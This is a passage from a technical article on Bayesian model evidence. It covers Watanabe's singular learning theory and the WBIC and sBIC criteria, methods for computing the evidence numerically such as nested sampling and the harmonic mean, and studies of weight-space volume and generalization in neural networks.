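−ln p(D) = N L_N(θ₀) + λ ln N − (m−1) ln ln N + O(1).

The O(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as N grows. The proof uses a 1964 theorem of the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka on *resolution of singularities*. However tangled the set of optimal parameters is, one can find new coordinates u in which, locally, the loss is a product of powers:

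K = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ... u_d^(2k_d).

The change of coordinates also stretches or squeezes volume, which multiplies the prior density by another product of powers, |u₁^(h₁) ... u_d^(h_d)|. Each coordinate has a volume exponent, (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest of these exponents anywhere on the optimal set is λ, because the region whose volume shrinks most slowly dominates the integral. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that have this minimum exponent at the same point.

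The loss a²b² is already in product form, and both coordinates have exponent ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|, so the exponent is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Watanabe's example is a small neural network with three parameters and the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. After resolution the smallest exponent is 3/4, so the leading penalty is (3/4) ln N, half of the (3/2) ln N that BIC would subtract.

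In the same coordinates, the sampling noise in the log-likelihood is proportional to √(NK). In the region that matters, NK is about 1, so the noise is also of order 1 and changes only the bounded remainder.

For a regular model, the region K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the theorem agrees with BIC. A singular model with a positive prior density cannot have a larger λ, because K rises at most quadratically near any optimum inside the parameter space, and the region therefore contains a ball with a radius proportional to √ε. In the terms that grow with N, BIC's penalty is thus either right or too large.

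### Values for mixtures and matrix products

The theorem can be checked by simulation for the two-Gaussian mixture. The learning coefficient is 3/2, half the parameter count, if the data come from two separate components, and 3/4 if they come from one. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, drew 200 samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 100, computed each evidence by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior, and measured how fast the penalty grew with ln N. The slope was 1.49 for a true mixture with means at −2 and 2, and 0.81 for a single standard Gaussian, which is close to the predicted 0.75 and far from the 1.5 that BIC assumes.

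Reduced-rank regression is a second case where λ is known. It predicts several outputs from several inputs through a product of two matrices, BA, where A maps the inputs to H intermediate numbers and B maps those to the outputs. Watanabe used six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. The table gives λ for models of different rank, alongside two parameter counts. The estimates come from averages over 100 simulated data sets of 500 observations each.

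| Rank H of the model | Half the matrix entries | Half the dimension of the set of distributions | λ, exact | λ, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 17 | 16.53 |

Counting the entries of A and B overstates the number of parameters because many pairs of matrices have the same product. Analysts usually correct for this by using the dimension of the set of distributions. This works up to the true rank but not beyond it, where the true distribution lies at a singularity of the larger model. For example, when N is 500, going from rank 3 to rank 4 raises the BIC penalty by 15.5 nats, but the increase under the theorem is 7.5 nats, including the effect of the multiplicity of 2. Drton and Plummer connect this to BIC's known tendency to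 select ranks that are too low.

### A criterion that samples at a higher temperature

The theorem cannot be applied directly, because λ depends on the true distribution. In the regression example, we would need to know the rank to calculate the penalty that helps to choose it. The *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, WBIC, can be calculated without knowing λ. Watanabe raises the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, which flattens the posterior. WBIC is the average of N L_N(θ) over this flattened posterior, with β = 1/ln N.

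The choice of β follows from the volume law. Under the flattened posterior, the excess loss ε has a density roughly proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−βNε), ignoring the logarithm. Its mean is λ/(βN), so the total excess loss over the N observations averages λ/β nats. Setting β to 1/ln N turns this into λ ln N, the penalty in the theorem. The method does not require knowing λ in advance, because the sampler explores the volume near the optimum. Comparing the averages at two values of β gives an estimate of λ, which is how Watanabe obtained the last column of the table. Researchers now use related estimators on trained networks.

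In the regression experiment, WBIC selected the correct rank in all 100 data sets. On average, its score was 6.8 nats worse for rank 4 than for rank 3, close to the theoretical difference of 7.5.

WBIC matches the evidence only in the terms that grow fastest, and those terms never include the prior's width. For some singular models, the difference also includes a random term of order √(ln N). Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, tested WBIC on 50 measurements of a Gaussian mean, with prior variances of 10, 100 and 1,000. It usually overestimated the evidence, and the error grew with the variance. When the mean of the measurements equals the prior's centre, the true penalties for the three variances are 3.1, 4.3 and 5.4 nats, while the WBIC penalty is just under 2 each time. BIC is insensitive to prior width in the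 same way. Friel, McKeone and Oates (2016), in a discussion of Drton and Plummer's article, report overestimates for Gaussian mixtures too, especially in small samples.

### Averaging over possible truths

Drton and Plummer's *singular BIC*, or sBIC, uses the known values of λ instead of sampling. For the two-Gaussian mixture there are two candidate approximations to the evidence. If the truth is a single Gaussian, the evidence is about A = (best-fit likelihood) × N^(−3/4). If the truth has two components, it is about B = (best-fit likelihood) × N^(−3/2). The natural estimate is an average of A and B, weighted by the posterior probabilities of one component and of two. Those probabilities depend on the evidences E₁ and E₂ that one is trying to find, so Drton and Plummer solve for them together:

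E₂ = (A E₁ + B E₂) / (E₁ + E₂),

where E₁ is the ordinary BIC approximation for the single Gaussian. This is a quadratic equation with one positive solution. With more than two models, one works upwards from the smallest.

Suppose there are 100 observations and the mixture fits better by 1 nat. BIC then favours the single Gaussian by 37 to 1, but sBIC by only 1.8 to 1. If the mixture fits better by 10 nats, sBIC favours it by 247 to 1 and BIC by 220 to 1. The criteria nearly agree in the second case because, with such a large improvement in fit, the larger penalty is clearly the right one.

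In simulations with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5, sBIC chose the correct rank in the vast majority of 200 data sets of 300 observations each. BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, both were almost always right. WBIC's choices varied more, though Drton and Plummer used a default prior and expect that tuning the prior would help.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that sBIC requires λ and m in advance, which limits the problems it can treat. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) adds to the known values with exact formulas for models that explain the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. Where exact values are unknown, an upper bound on λ can replace them. If the optimal parameters form a set of dimension f, λ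 is at most (d − f)/2.

The bounds also show how strongly the prior matters. In *latent class analysis*, each person belongs to one of several hidden classes, and each class has its own probability of answering yes to each question. With eight questions, an additional class adds nine parameters, so BIC increases the penalty by 4.5 ln N. But if the class is superfluous, the model can give it almost no members, and then its eight answer probabilities hardly matter. The prior on the class sizes has a setting φ, which is 1 for a uniform prior, and higher values make nearly empty classes less plausible. In sBIC, a superfluous class adds (φ/2) ln N to the penalty. The table shows how often each criterion found the true number of classes in 100 simulated samples with four classes of equal size.

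| People | BIC | sBIC, φ = 4.5 | sBIC, φ = 4 | sBIC, φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 79 | 85 | 61 |
| 100 | 53 | 100 | 96 | 62 |
| 200 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 78 |

With φ = 1, sBIC selected six classes, the most allowed, in nearly every sample. Drton and Plummer therefore advise against the uniform prior here and suggest φ of about 4 or 4.5. However, if the prior density on the answer probabilities is positive everywhere, the penalty in the evidence cannot exceed the one at φ = 4. The value 4.5 is therefore chosen to select well and does not approximate the evidence under such a prior.

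### How the preferred region changes with the amount of data

The theorem also applies to parts of a parameter space. Restricting the integral to the neighbourhood of one solution gives the same formula, with the λ of that neighbourhood. If two regions fit equally well but have different values of λ, the posterior probability of the region with the smaller λ therefore grows relative to the other's as N raised to the difference between the two values.

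If the region with the smaller λ fits slightly worse, which region the posterior favours can depend on the number of observations, N. Suppose region 1 fits worse than region 2 by 0.01 nats per observation, but its λ is smaller by 2. Leaving out the constant terms, the posterior starts to favour region 2 when 0.01 N exceeds 2 ln N, at about 1,460 observations. At 1,000 observations it favours region 1 by 45 to 1, and at 2,000 it favours region 2 by 120 to 1. In Balasubramanian's version of such a switch, the ratio of the two volumes was fixed. Here the ratio shifts towards the simpler region as N grows, so the switch happens later.

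*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives the same trade-off for agents that learn by reward, replacing the loss with the reward an agent forgoes. A typical switch lowers the loss and raises λ. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) warns that predictions of switches are unreliable at small N, where the constant terms matter. In the example above, a constant of 2 nats in favour of region 1 moves the switch from 1,460 to about 1,690 observations. If the loss difference were 0.5 nats, the same constant would move it from 9 observations to 15.

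### Conditions and objections

The theorem requires a bounded parameter space whose boundary is described by analytic functions (functions that equal their power series). The log-likelihood ratio must also be analytic in the parameters, and the prior must be smooth and may vanish only in an analytic way. Gaussian mixtures need an extra argument. If their variances are unknown, the likelihood has no maximum, because a component can shrink onto a single data point. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) notes that any criterion based on the maximum likelihood is then undefined. Drton and Plummer set a lower limit on the variances.

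The most restrictive condition is *relatively finite variance*. Near the optimum, the average of the squared log-likelihood ratio between θ₀ and θ must be at most a constant times the average of the ratio itself. As *From Global to Local* (2025) explains, this also requires all the optimal parameters to give the same distribution. The condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or if the true distribution is regular for the model, but it can fail otherwise. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) treats models with several different distributions that are equally close to the true one. By chance, one of them fits a given sample better than the others, by an amount that grows as √N, and that distribution dominates the evidence. At N = 10,000, √N is 100 and ln N is 9.2, so this effect can be much larger than the complexity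 penalty, which grows as ln N.

Another objection is that λ can be misleading in finite samples, because it depends on the exact truth and can jump when the truth changes slightly. If the data come from two equally common Gaussians whose means are 0.2 apart, λ is 3/2. But the relative entropy between this mixture and the nearest single Gaussian is only 0.000025 nats, so it takes about 40,000 observations to gain 1 nat from the second component. Until then, the evidence behaves as if λ were 3/4. Drton and Plummer acknowledge that the theorem fixes the truth and lets N grow, and they know of no version that holds uniformly over all truths. Averaging over smaller models in sBIC is meant to imitate such a uniform result.

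*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on Watanabe's singular learning theory, adds that the error at finite N may be very large in models with many parameters. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) addresses this weakness with bounds that also hold for finite samples.

The learning coefficient also depends on how the modeller introduces the redundancy. The model y = θx has one parameter and is regular. Writing θ = ab, with a and b uniform between 0 and 1, gives the same distributions but concentrates the prior on θ near 0, where its density, ln(1/θ), goes to infinity. The probability that θ is below 0.01 rises from 0.01 to 0.056, which is the difference between the last two rows of the first table. If the modeller writes θ = 1 − ab instead, the prior favours values near 1. The smaller penalty is therefore a preference for certain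 distributions, and the theorem does not guarantee that they are simple in any other sense. *my criticism of singular learning theory* uses a polynomial model with 15 parameters, to which the theorem applies, to dispute that the theory explains why such models predict new data well.

The Jeffreys prior removes this preference because its density is zero wherever det J is zero. With that prior, λ is at least d/2, so the evidence penalizes a singular model at least as heavily as BIC does. Watanabe recommends the Jeffreys prior for finding the true model when it is among the candidates, but considers it inappropriate when none of them is true, because a larger model with a small λ can then come closer to the truth with little penalty.

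## Computing the evidence numerically

The Laplace approximation is unreliable when the posterior has an irregular shape, as it does for many singular models, so researchers have to estimate the evidence by sampling. This is hard because the likelihood is appreciable in only a tiny fraction of the prior's volume. Skilling (2006), in *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation*, puts this fraction at roughly e^(−H), where H is the relative entropy from prior to posterior. One of the paper's test problems has ten parameters, a uniform prior inside a ball of radius 1, and a Gaussian likelihood at the centre with standard deviation 0.01 in each direction. H is 32.8 nats, so the posterior occupies about 6 parts in 10¹⁵ of the prior's volume.

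In principle, one could estimate the evidence by averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior, but here a billion draws would almost certainly all miss the peak. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 would find it but need more than 10²⁰ points. As *A comparison of Bayesian sampling algorithms for high-dimensional particle physics and cosmology* (2024) notes, standard numerical integration quickly fails as parameters are added.

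Sampling from the posterior has the opposite problem. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), is a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of the posterior densities at two points, so the evidence cancels. The samples lie in the right region, but they contain almost no information about how far the prior extends beyond it. In the test of whether a mean is zero, for example, they would hardly change if the prior were ten times wider.

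### Nested sampling

Skilling's method is based on sorting parameter values by likelihood. Let X be the prior probability of the parameter values whose likelihood exceeds a given level. As the level rises, X falls from 1 to 0, and the evidence is the area under the curve of likelihood against X. This turns an integral over any number of parameters into an integral over one variable.

An algorithm can estimate X without the impossible task of sorting every parameter value. It draws n points from the prior, removes the one with the lowest likelihood, and replaces it with a new draw from the prior that must have a higher likelihood than the point removed. The n points are then spread evenly over the remaining prior volume, and the process repeats. The removed point has the largest X of the n. As fractions of the remaining volume, the X values are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the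 logarithm of the largest of n such numbers averages −1/n. Each removal therefore multiplies the remaining volume by about exp(−1/n). To estimate the evidence, the algorithm multiplies the likelihood of each removed point by the volume lost with it, sums these products, and finally adds the average likelihood of the surviving points times the volume that is left.

For the coin that came up heads 12 times in 20 tosses, suppose n is 4 and the first draws from a uniform prior are 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.81. The table gives each likelihood divided by the maximum likelihood, so the products add up to the Occam factor.

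| Step | Bias removed | Likelihood / best fit | Volume removed | Product | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.000005 | 0.221 | 0.000 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.076 | 0.172 | 0.013 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.095 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.232 | 0.104 | 0.024 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.339 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.637 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.65 |
| Survivors | 0.52, 0.56, 0.62, 0.65 | 0.897 (average) | 0.223 | 0.200 | |

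The total is 0.318, and the exact Occam factor is 0.265. Most of the error comes from using expected volumes instead of the actual ones. After the second step, the table assumes that 0.61 of the prior is left, but the biases that fit better than a bias of 0.35 run from 0.35 to 0.82, so the actual volume is 0.47.

Skilling's error estimate follows from the same uncertainty. Reaching the bulk of the posterior takes about nH steps, give or take √(nH), and each step changes the log volume by 1/n, so the log evidence is uncertain by about √(H/n). For the coin, where H is 0.86, the estimate is 0.46 nats and the actual error is 0.18. In the ten-parameter problem, the true log evidence is −37.8, and a run with a single point gave −42.7 ± 5.5. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 3,300 points and more than 100,000 replacements.

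Finding each replacement takes the most work. In the test problem one can draw it directly from a smaller ball. In general, the algorithm copies a surviving point and moves it by a random walk that never drops below the current likelihood threshold. Skilling estimates that the walk needs about d steps, where d is the number of parameters. If H also grows in proportion to d, n must do the same to keep the error fixed, and the total work grows roughly as d³. The error estimate also assumes that the walks are long enough to make each new point independent of the one copied.

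There is no rigorous rule for when to stop, because the running total may level off before a tiny region with a very high likelihood is found. If the highest possible likelihood is known, as it is for the coin, it limits how much the remaining volume can add. After six steps the remaining volume can add at most 0.223, so with these volumes the total cannot exceed 0.341.

### Thermodynamic integration

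Thermodynamic integration uses the same flattened posteriors as WBIC, with powers β that run from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). The derivative of ln ∫ p(D | θ)^β p(θ) dθ with respect to β is the mean log-likelihood under the flattened posterior. The integral equals 1 at β = 0 and the evidence at β = 1, so

ln p(D) = ∫₀¹ (mean log-likelihood at power β) dβ.

According to *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree* (2018), Lartillot and Philippe brought thermodynamic integration from physics into evolutionary biology in 2006. The usual procedure is to run MCMC at a fixed set of powers of the likelihood, then integrate the average log-likelihoods over those powers with the trapezoid rule, as described in *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* (2026).

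The estimate depends strongly on the choice of powers. In the Gaussian-mean test with τ = 1, the mean log-likelihood, relative to the best fit, is −53.1 at β = 0, −4.6 at β = 0.1 and −0.5 at β = 1. The exact integral is −2.34. With eleven equally spaced powers, the trapezoid rule gives −4.03, which makes the evidence too small by a factor of five. Raising the same eleven numbers to the fifth power puts most of them near zero and gives −2.50. *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* (2012) shows that the slope of the curve at each β equals the variance of the log-likelihood there, so the samples can be used to decide where the powers need to be close together.

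The method can fail badly if the posterior changes abruptly as β rises. Suppose a broad region holds a tenth of the prior probability, and a narrow region holds only e^(−40) of it but has a log-likelihood 50 nats higher. The narrow region contributes about 200,000 times as much to the evidence, but at power β it outweighs the broad region only if 50β exceeds 37.7, which means β must exceed about 0.75. At lower powers the samples stay in the broad region. Beyond 0.75 they would have to jump to a region with e^(−38) times the prior probability, which they will almost certainly never do. The calculation will then miss nearly all of the evidence, with no sign of an error. *Nested Sampling Methods* (2021) notes that mixture models commonly produce such transitions.

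Skilling argues that nested sampling avoids this failure because it shrinks the volume at a steady rate no matter how the likelihood rises. But at least one of the n points still has to land on the slopes of the narrow peak. If those slopes are narrow too, nested sampling will also miss the peak.

### The harmonic mean and its repair

In 1994, Michael Newton and Adrian Raftery proposed a method that needs much less computation. The posterior average of 1/p(D | θ) is 1/p(D), because the likelihood cancels and the prior integrates to 1. The evidence can therefore be estimated by the harmonic mean of the likelihoods of the posterior samples, which every MCMC run already provides.

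The variance of this average is often infinite. It depends on the integral of the prior divided by the likelihood, and far from the peak the likelihood usually falls much faster than the prior. In the Gaussian-mean test the integral diverges whenever Nτ² is 1 or more, and here it is 100. In practice, samples of realistic size give a large bias. Each region contributes to the average in proportion to its prior probability, but a million posterior draws typically cover only about −0.24 to 0.73. That range holds 36% of the prior probability, so the estimated evidence is nearly three times the true value. With τ = 10 the estimate would hardly change, although the true evidence is ten times smaller.

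Alan Gelfand and Dipak Dey proposed a remedy, also in 1994. They average φ(θ) / [p(D | θ) p(θ)] over the posterior, where φ is any normalized density. The average is still 1/p(D), but φ can be concentrated in the region that the samples cover. If φ were the posterior, every term would equal exactly 1/p(D). Using the posterior would require knowing the evidence, but an approximation is enough if its tails are thinner than the posterior's. In the Gaussian-mean test, a Gaussian φ with 90% of the posterior variance gives the evidence to about 0.2% from a thousand independent draws.

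The *learned harmonic mean estimator* finds φ by training a normalizing flow on some of the posterior samples. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a simple Gaussian into a complicated distribution whose density it can calculate. The method then narrows the Gaussian slightly, which thins the tails of φ, and computes the average over the remaining samples.

Standard flows have trouble with posteriors with several separate peaks, because they leave bridges of probability between the peaks where the posterior has almost none. Polanska and McEwen (2026), in *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors*, replace them with a more flexible flow that moves points continuously from noise to the posterior. They tested the method on five separate Gaussian peaks in 20 dimensions, where the exact evidence is known, and its estimates were accurate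 over 100 repetitions. However, they drew the posterior samples directly from the five known peaks, so the test did not cover MCMC runs that miss a peak, which the estimator cannot correct for.

### Counting planets

Dobson and colleagues applied the earlier version of the estimator to stars whose velocities wobble because of orbiting planets. They fitted 18 models to each of six stars with one known planet. The models combined circular or elongated orbits, independent or correlated stellar noise, and no drift, a linear drift or a quadratic drift in the star's velocity. For a seventh star, TOI-544, they compared 72 models with one or two planets. The best two-planet model had a log evidence 20.1 nats higher than the best one-planet model, which corresponds to odds of about 500 million to one.

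For the star GJ 1214, the evidence favoured correlated noise by 2.5 nats, while the simpler criteria, AIC and BIC, favoured independent noise by 3.2 and 9.4 nats because they apply their full penalty to every noise parameter. Separate measurements show that the star's brightness varies as it rotates, which supports the correlated-noise model. For TOI-1055, the choice of noise model changed the estimated pull of the planet on the star by a factor of three.

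The weak point is that many models were excluded. Only 28 of the 72 for TOI-544 passed the checks, and for K2-265 every model with a uniform prior on orbital eccentricity failed. The one that Dobson and colleagues illustrate had a second posterior peak at an eccentricity near 1, which is physically impossible here because the planet would pass through its star. Excluding such models is safer than trusting a bad evidence estimate, and AIC and BIC would have returned a value regardless. But ranking the remaining models doesn't show how the excluded ones compare. For GJ 1214, the excluded models included the eccentric-orbit version of the preferred model.

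### Models that can only simulate

For some models, even the likelihood is impractical to compute. In an epidemic where health workers record only who recovers and when, the likelihood is a sum over every possible history of unrecorded infections. But simulating an outbreak is easy, so Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, estimate the evidence from simulations, without estimating any parameters. They draw parameter values from the prior, simulate a data set from each, and train a normalizing flow on the simulated data sets alone. These data sets follow the distribution in MacKay's picture of a model spreading its probability over all possible data, so the flow's density at the observed data estimates the evidence.

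In one test, they compared a model in which everyone is equally susceptible with one in which susceptibility varies among five age groups. The data were the final number of cases in each group. They trained a flow on 2,000 simulations from each model, then generated 1,000 new outbreaks from each. They counted a model as chosen if the Bayes factor in its favor was above 3.2.

| Model that generated the data | Correct choice | Wrong choice | No choice |
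|---|---|---|---|
| Equal susceptibility | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| Susceptibility varies by age | 65% | 10% | 25% |

These figures alone don't measure the error in the evidence estimates, because even exact evidences would often be inconclusive with only five numbers per outbreak.

Chatha and colleagues compared models of a real influenza outbreak, on the island of Tristan da Cunha in 1971. The 59 daily counts were too many to use directly, so the team averaged the counts over three-day windows to get 20 numbers. The resulting Bayes factors are for the averages, and they could differ from those for the daily counts if the averaging removed something that distinguishes the models. The evidence was highest for two explanations of the second wave, a delay before recovered people became immune and a mutation of the virus. An earlier analysis using AIC had also rated the delay highly, but had placed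 the mutation in the middle of the ranking.

### Checking a result and choosing a method

The most direct check is to run the method on a problem of similar shape whose answer is known. Another is to repeat the calculation with new random numbers, since the spread of the results should match the claimed error. Polanska and McEwen did both. Repeated runs can all miss the same peak, so it also helps to compare methods that fail in different ways. For the star HD 18599, Dobson and colleagues found that the evidence favoured a linear over a quadratic drift by 12.7 nats, while an earlier study with nested sampling had found 10.2. The data were not identical, so the comparison supports the preference for a linear drift but not the exact value.

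Some checks are specific to a method. For the learned harmonic mean, the estimates should have roughly Gaussian scatter, and Dobson and colleagues rejected models whose estimates had much heavier tails. Chatha and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real simulations from samples generated by the flow, and for the influenza models they required its accuracy to be at most 60%, where 50% is guessing. When simulation takes little compute, one can also test the Bayes factors directly by generating equally many data sets from each model. Among the data sets with a computed Bayes factor near 10, about ten should come from the favoured model for each one from its rival.

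| Method | Main cost | Effect of dimension | Several peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sampling | A dedicated run with about nH replacements | Work grows roughly as d³ at fixed error | Copes if enough points reach each peak |
| Thermodynamic integration | A separate MCMC run for each power | Widely used with many parameters | Can miss a narrow peak entirely |
| Learned harmonic mean | Little beyond one MCMC run | Used with up to 159 parameters | Needs the newer flows and samples from every peak |
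| Neural estimation from simulations | Thousands of simulations and a trained network | Limited by the size of the data | Unaffected by peaks in the parameters |

The accuracy needed depends on the comparison. An error of half a nat would not change the conclusion about the second planet of TOI-544. For K2-265, the log evidence for a circular orbit is only 0.4 nats higher than for an elongated one, so a more precise calculation might reverse their order, but the odds would still be close to even.

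## Parameter volume in neural networks

Neural networks have thousands to billions of *weights*, the adjustable numbers that multiply the signals passing between units. Nobody can sample the whole space of weights thoroughly, so researchers studying large networks ask narrower questions, such as how much of the weight space around a trained network produces the same behavior.

MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to networks with a few dozen weights in 1992. A year later, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp approached the problem through description length. In their scheme, the sender adds random noise to each weight before transmitting it, and the weight's description length is the relative entropy from its noisy distribution to the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a weight of 0.5 takes 4.2 nats when it tolerates noise with standard deviation 0.01, but 0.4 nats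 when it tolerates noise with standard deviation 0.5. The sender can pick the noise using bits from another message. A receiver who has decoded the data can rerun the training, work out the noise and recover those bits.

The formula for the total message length is the exact identity for the negative log evidence, with the sender's noise distribution in place of the posterior. The length is at least −ln p(D) for any noise distribution, and equals −ln p(D) when the noise distribution is the posterior.

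In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for *flat minima*, large regions of weight space in which the error stays almost constant. A network's weights in such a region can be rounded coarsely with little effect on the error. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima take less information to describe and should therefore predict new data better than sharp ones.

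### The rescaling objection

Twenty years later, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum sharper without changing what the network computes. Their argument concerns networks of rectifier units, which pass on their input if positive and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it undoes the change.

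Rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of its loss without changing the function it computes. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and computes a × max(0, bx). Suppose the inputs are positive with an average square of 1, the correct output is x, and the loss is half the mean squared error, or ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and a loss of zero. But the curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second, so the second network is about 50 times sharper by this measure. Adjusting for the scale of each layer does not fully solve the problem, because rescaling individual units can also change the curvature while leaving the function the same.

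The reply is to replace curvature with the prior probability of all the weights whose outputs are within some relative entropy of the trained network's outputs. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that relative entropy, unlike flatness, stays the same when one rewrites the parameters. The prior probability of a set of weights also stays the same.

In the example, the weights with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form a narrow band that follows the curve ab = 1. Both networks lie in this band, so they have the same volume. The prior is necessary because the band has infinite area. With independent standard Gaussian priors on a and b, the band has a probability of about 1.3%.

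The objection still partly applies when one can only measure volume around a single set of weights, as with large networks. The prior density at (10, 0.1) is e⁻⁴⁹ times the density at (1, 1), so a local measurement would give the two copies very different volumes. It is therefore safest to compare local volumes between networks that were initialized and trained in similar ways.

### Whether simple functions fill weight space

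A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples with an enormous number of different functions, most of which would predict new data badly, but training tends to find one that predicts well. According to the *volume hypothesis*, this happens because functions that generalize occupy much more of weight space than functions that do not, so almost any method of finding weights that fit the examples would find ones that generalize. In Bayesian terms, if the likelihood is 1 for weights that label every example correctly and 0 for the rest, the evidence is the prior probability of the weights that fit. Under the hypothesis, a typical draw from the posterior generalizes well.

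Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the idea on a small case, a network with ten layers of 40 units that takes seven binary inputs and outputs yes or no. There are 128 possible input combinations and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded the function that each produced. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K, which they measured by how well a compression algorithm could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

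Whether this preference is strong enough depends on how many functions have each level of complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with K = 100 are together a million times as probable as those with K = 0, and the preference for simple individual functions has little effect.

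Mingard and colleagues changed how probability was distributed across levels of complexity by changing the standard deviation of the random weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the distribution was nearly even. With 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability. The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The network with the larger standard deviation made far more errors when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex.

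They also predicted the outcome of training without running it. The chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples is (1−ε)^m. Multiplying this by the probability of drawing a function of the right complexity gave a distribution close to the one they found in 1,000 trained networks. This is good evidence for the volume hypothesis in a small network. They could not calculate the prediction for photographs and handwritten digits. There they showed only that a larger spread again came with more complex random functions and more errors.

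An earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), made the comparison for larger networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network until each fitted all its training examples, and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test set appeared. To first order, the frequencies matched the Bayesian probabilities. Critics replied that the Bayesian probabilities relied on an approximation that holds only for infinitely wide networks.

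The volume explanation also depends on the data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that whether a function generalizes depends on the true answers, which the weight space cannot determine. The architecture is biased toward simple functions, and functions with large volumes generalize when the true function is simple.

### Drawing networks until one fits

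The most direct test uses no gradients. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) drew random weights until a network labelled every training example correctly, a method it called guess and check. It reported that the resulting networks generalized much as trained ones do, and concluded that the training algorithm has only a secondary role. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had similarly found that for a small network that separates points on a spiral, the largest-volume solutions with no training errors had very high test accuracy.

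Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated guess and check and found a flaw in the comparison with SGD. They collected 2,000 networks by each method, all fitted to the same 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as the 2023 experiments had, test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%.

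The large weights had caused training to stop early. They make the outputs large, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every label is right, and the gradients vanish. They do not affect random sampling, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which label has the highest output.

These figures roughly separate the effects of the architecture and SGD on this task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Random sampling, which relies on the architecture alone, gives 83%, and SGD removes nearly four fifths of the remaining errors. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that random sampling had found. These networks already fitted the examples perfectly, but further training still improved almost all of them.

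Widening the network improved accuracy under SGD but not under random sampling, and it didn't change the share of weight space that fitted the examples. Adding layers lowered accuracy under random sampling, while accuracy under SGD either fell or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. The computation needed for random sampling rises exponentially with the number of examples, which limited their experiments to two classes and at most 32 images.

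Pakman and colleagues counted how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to accept a combination of accuracies the more often it has visited that combination. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties give the count for each one. The longest run took 645 hours.

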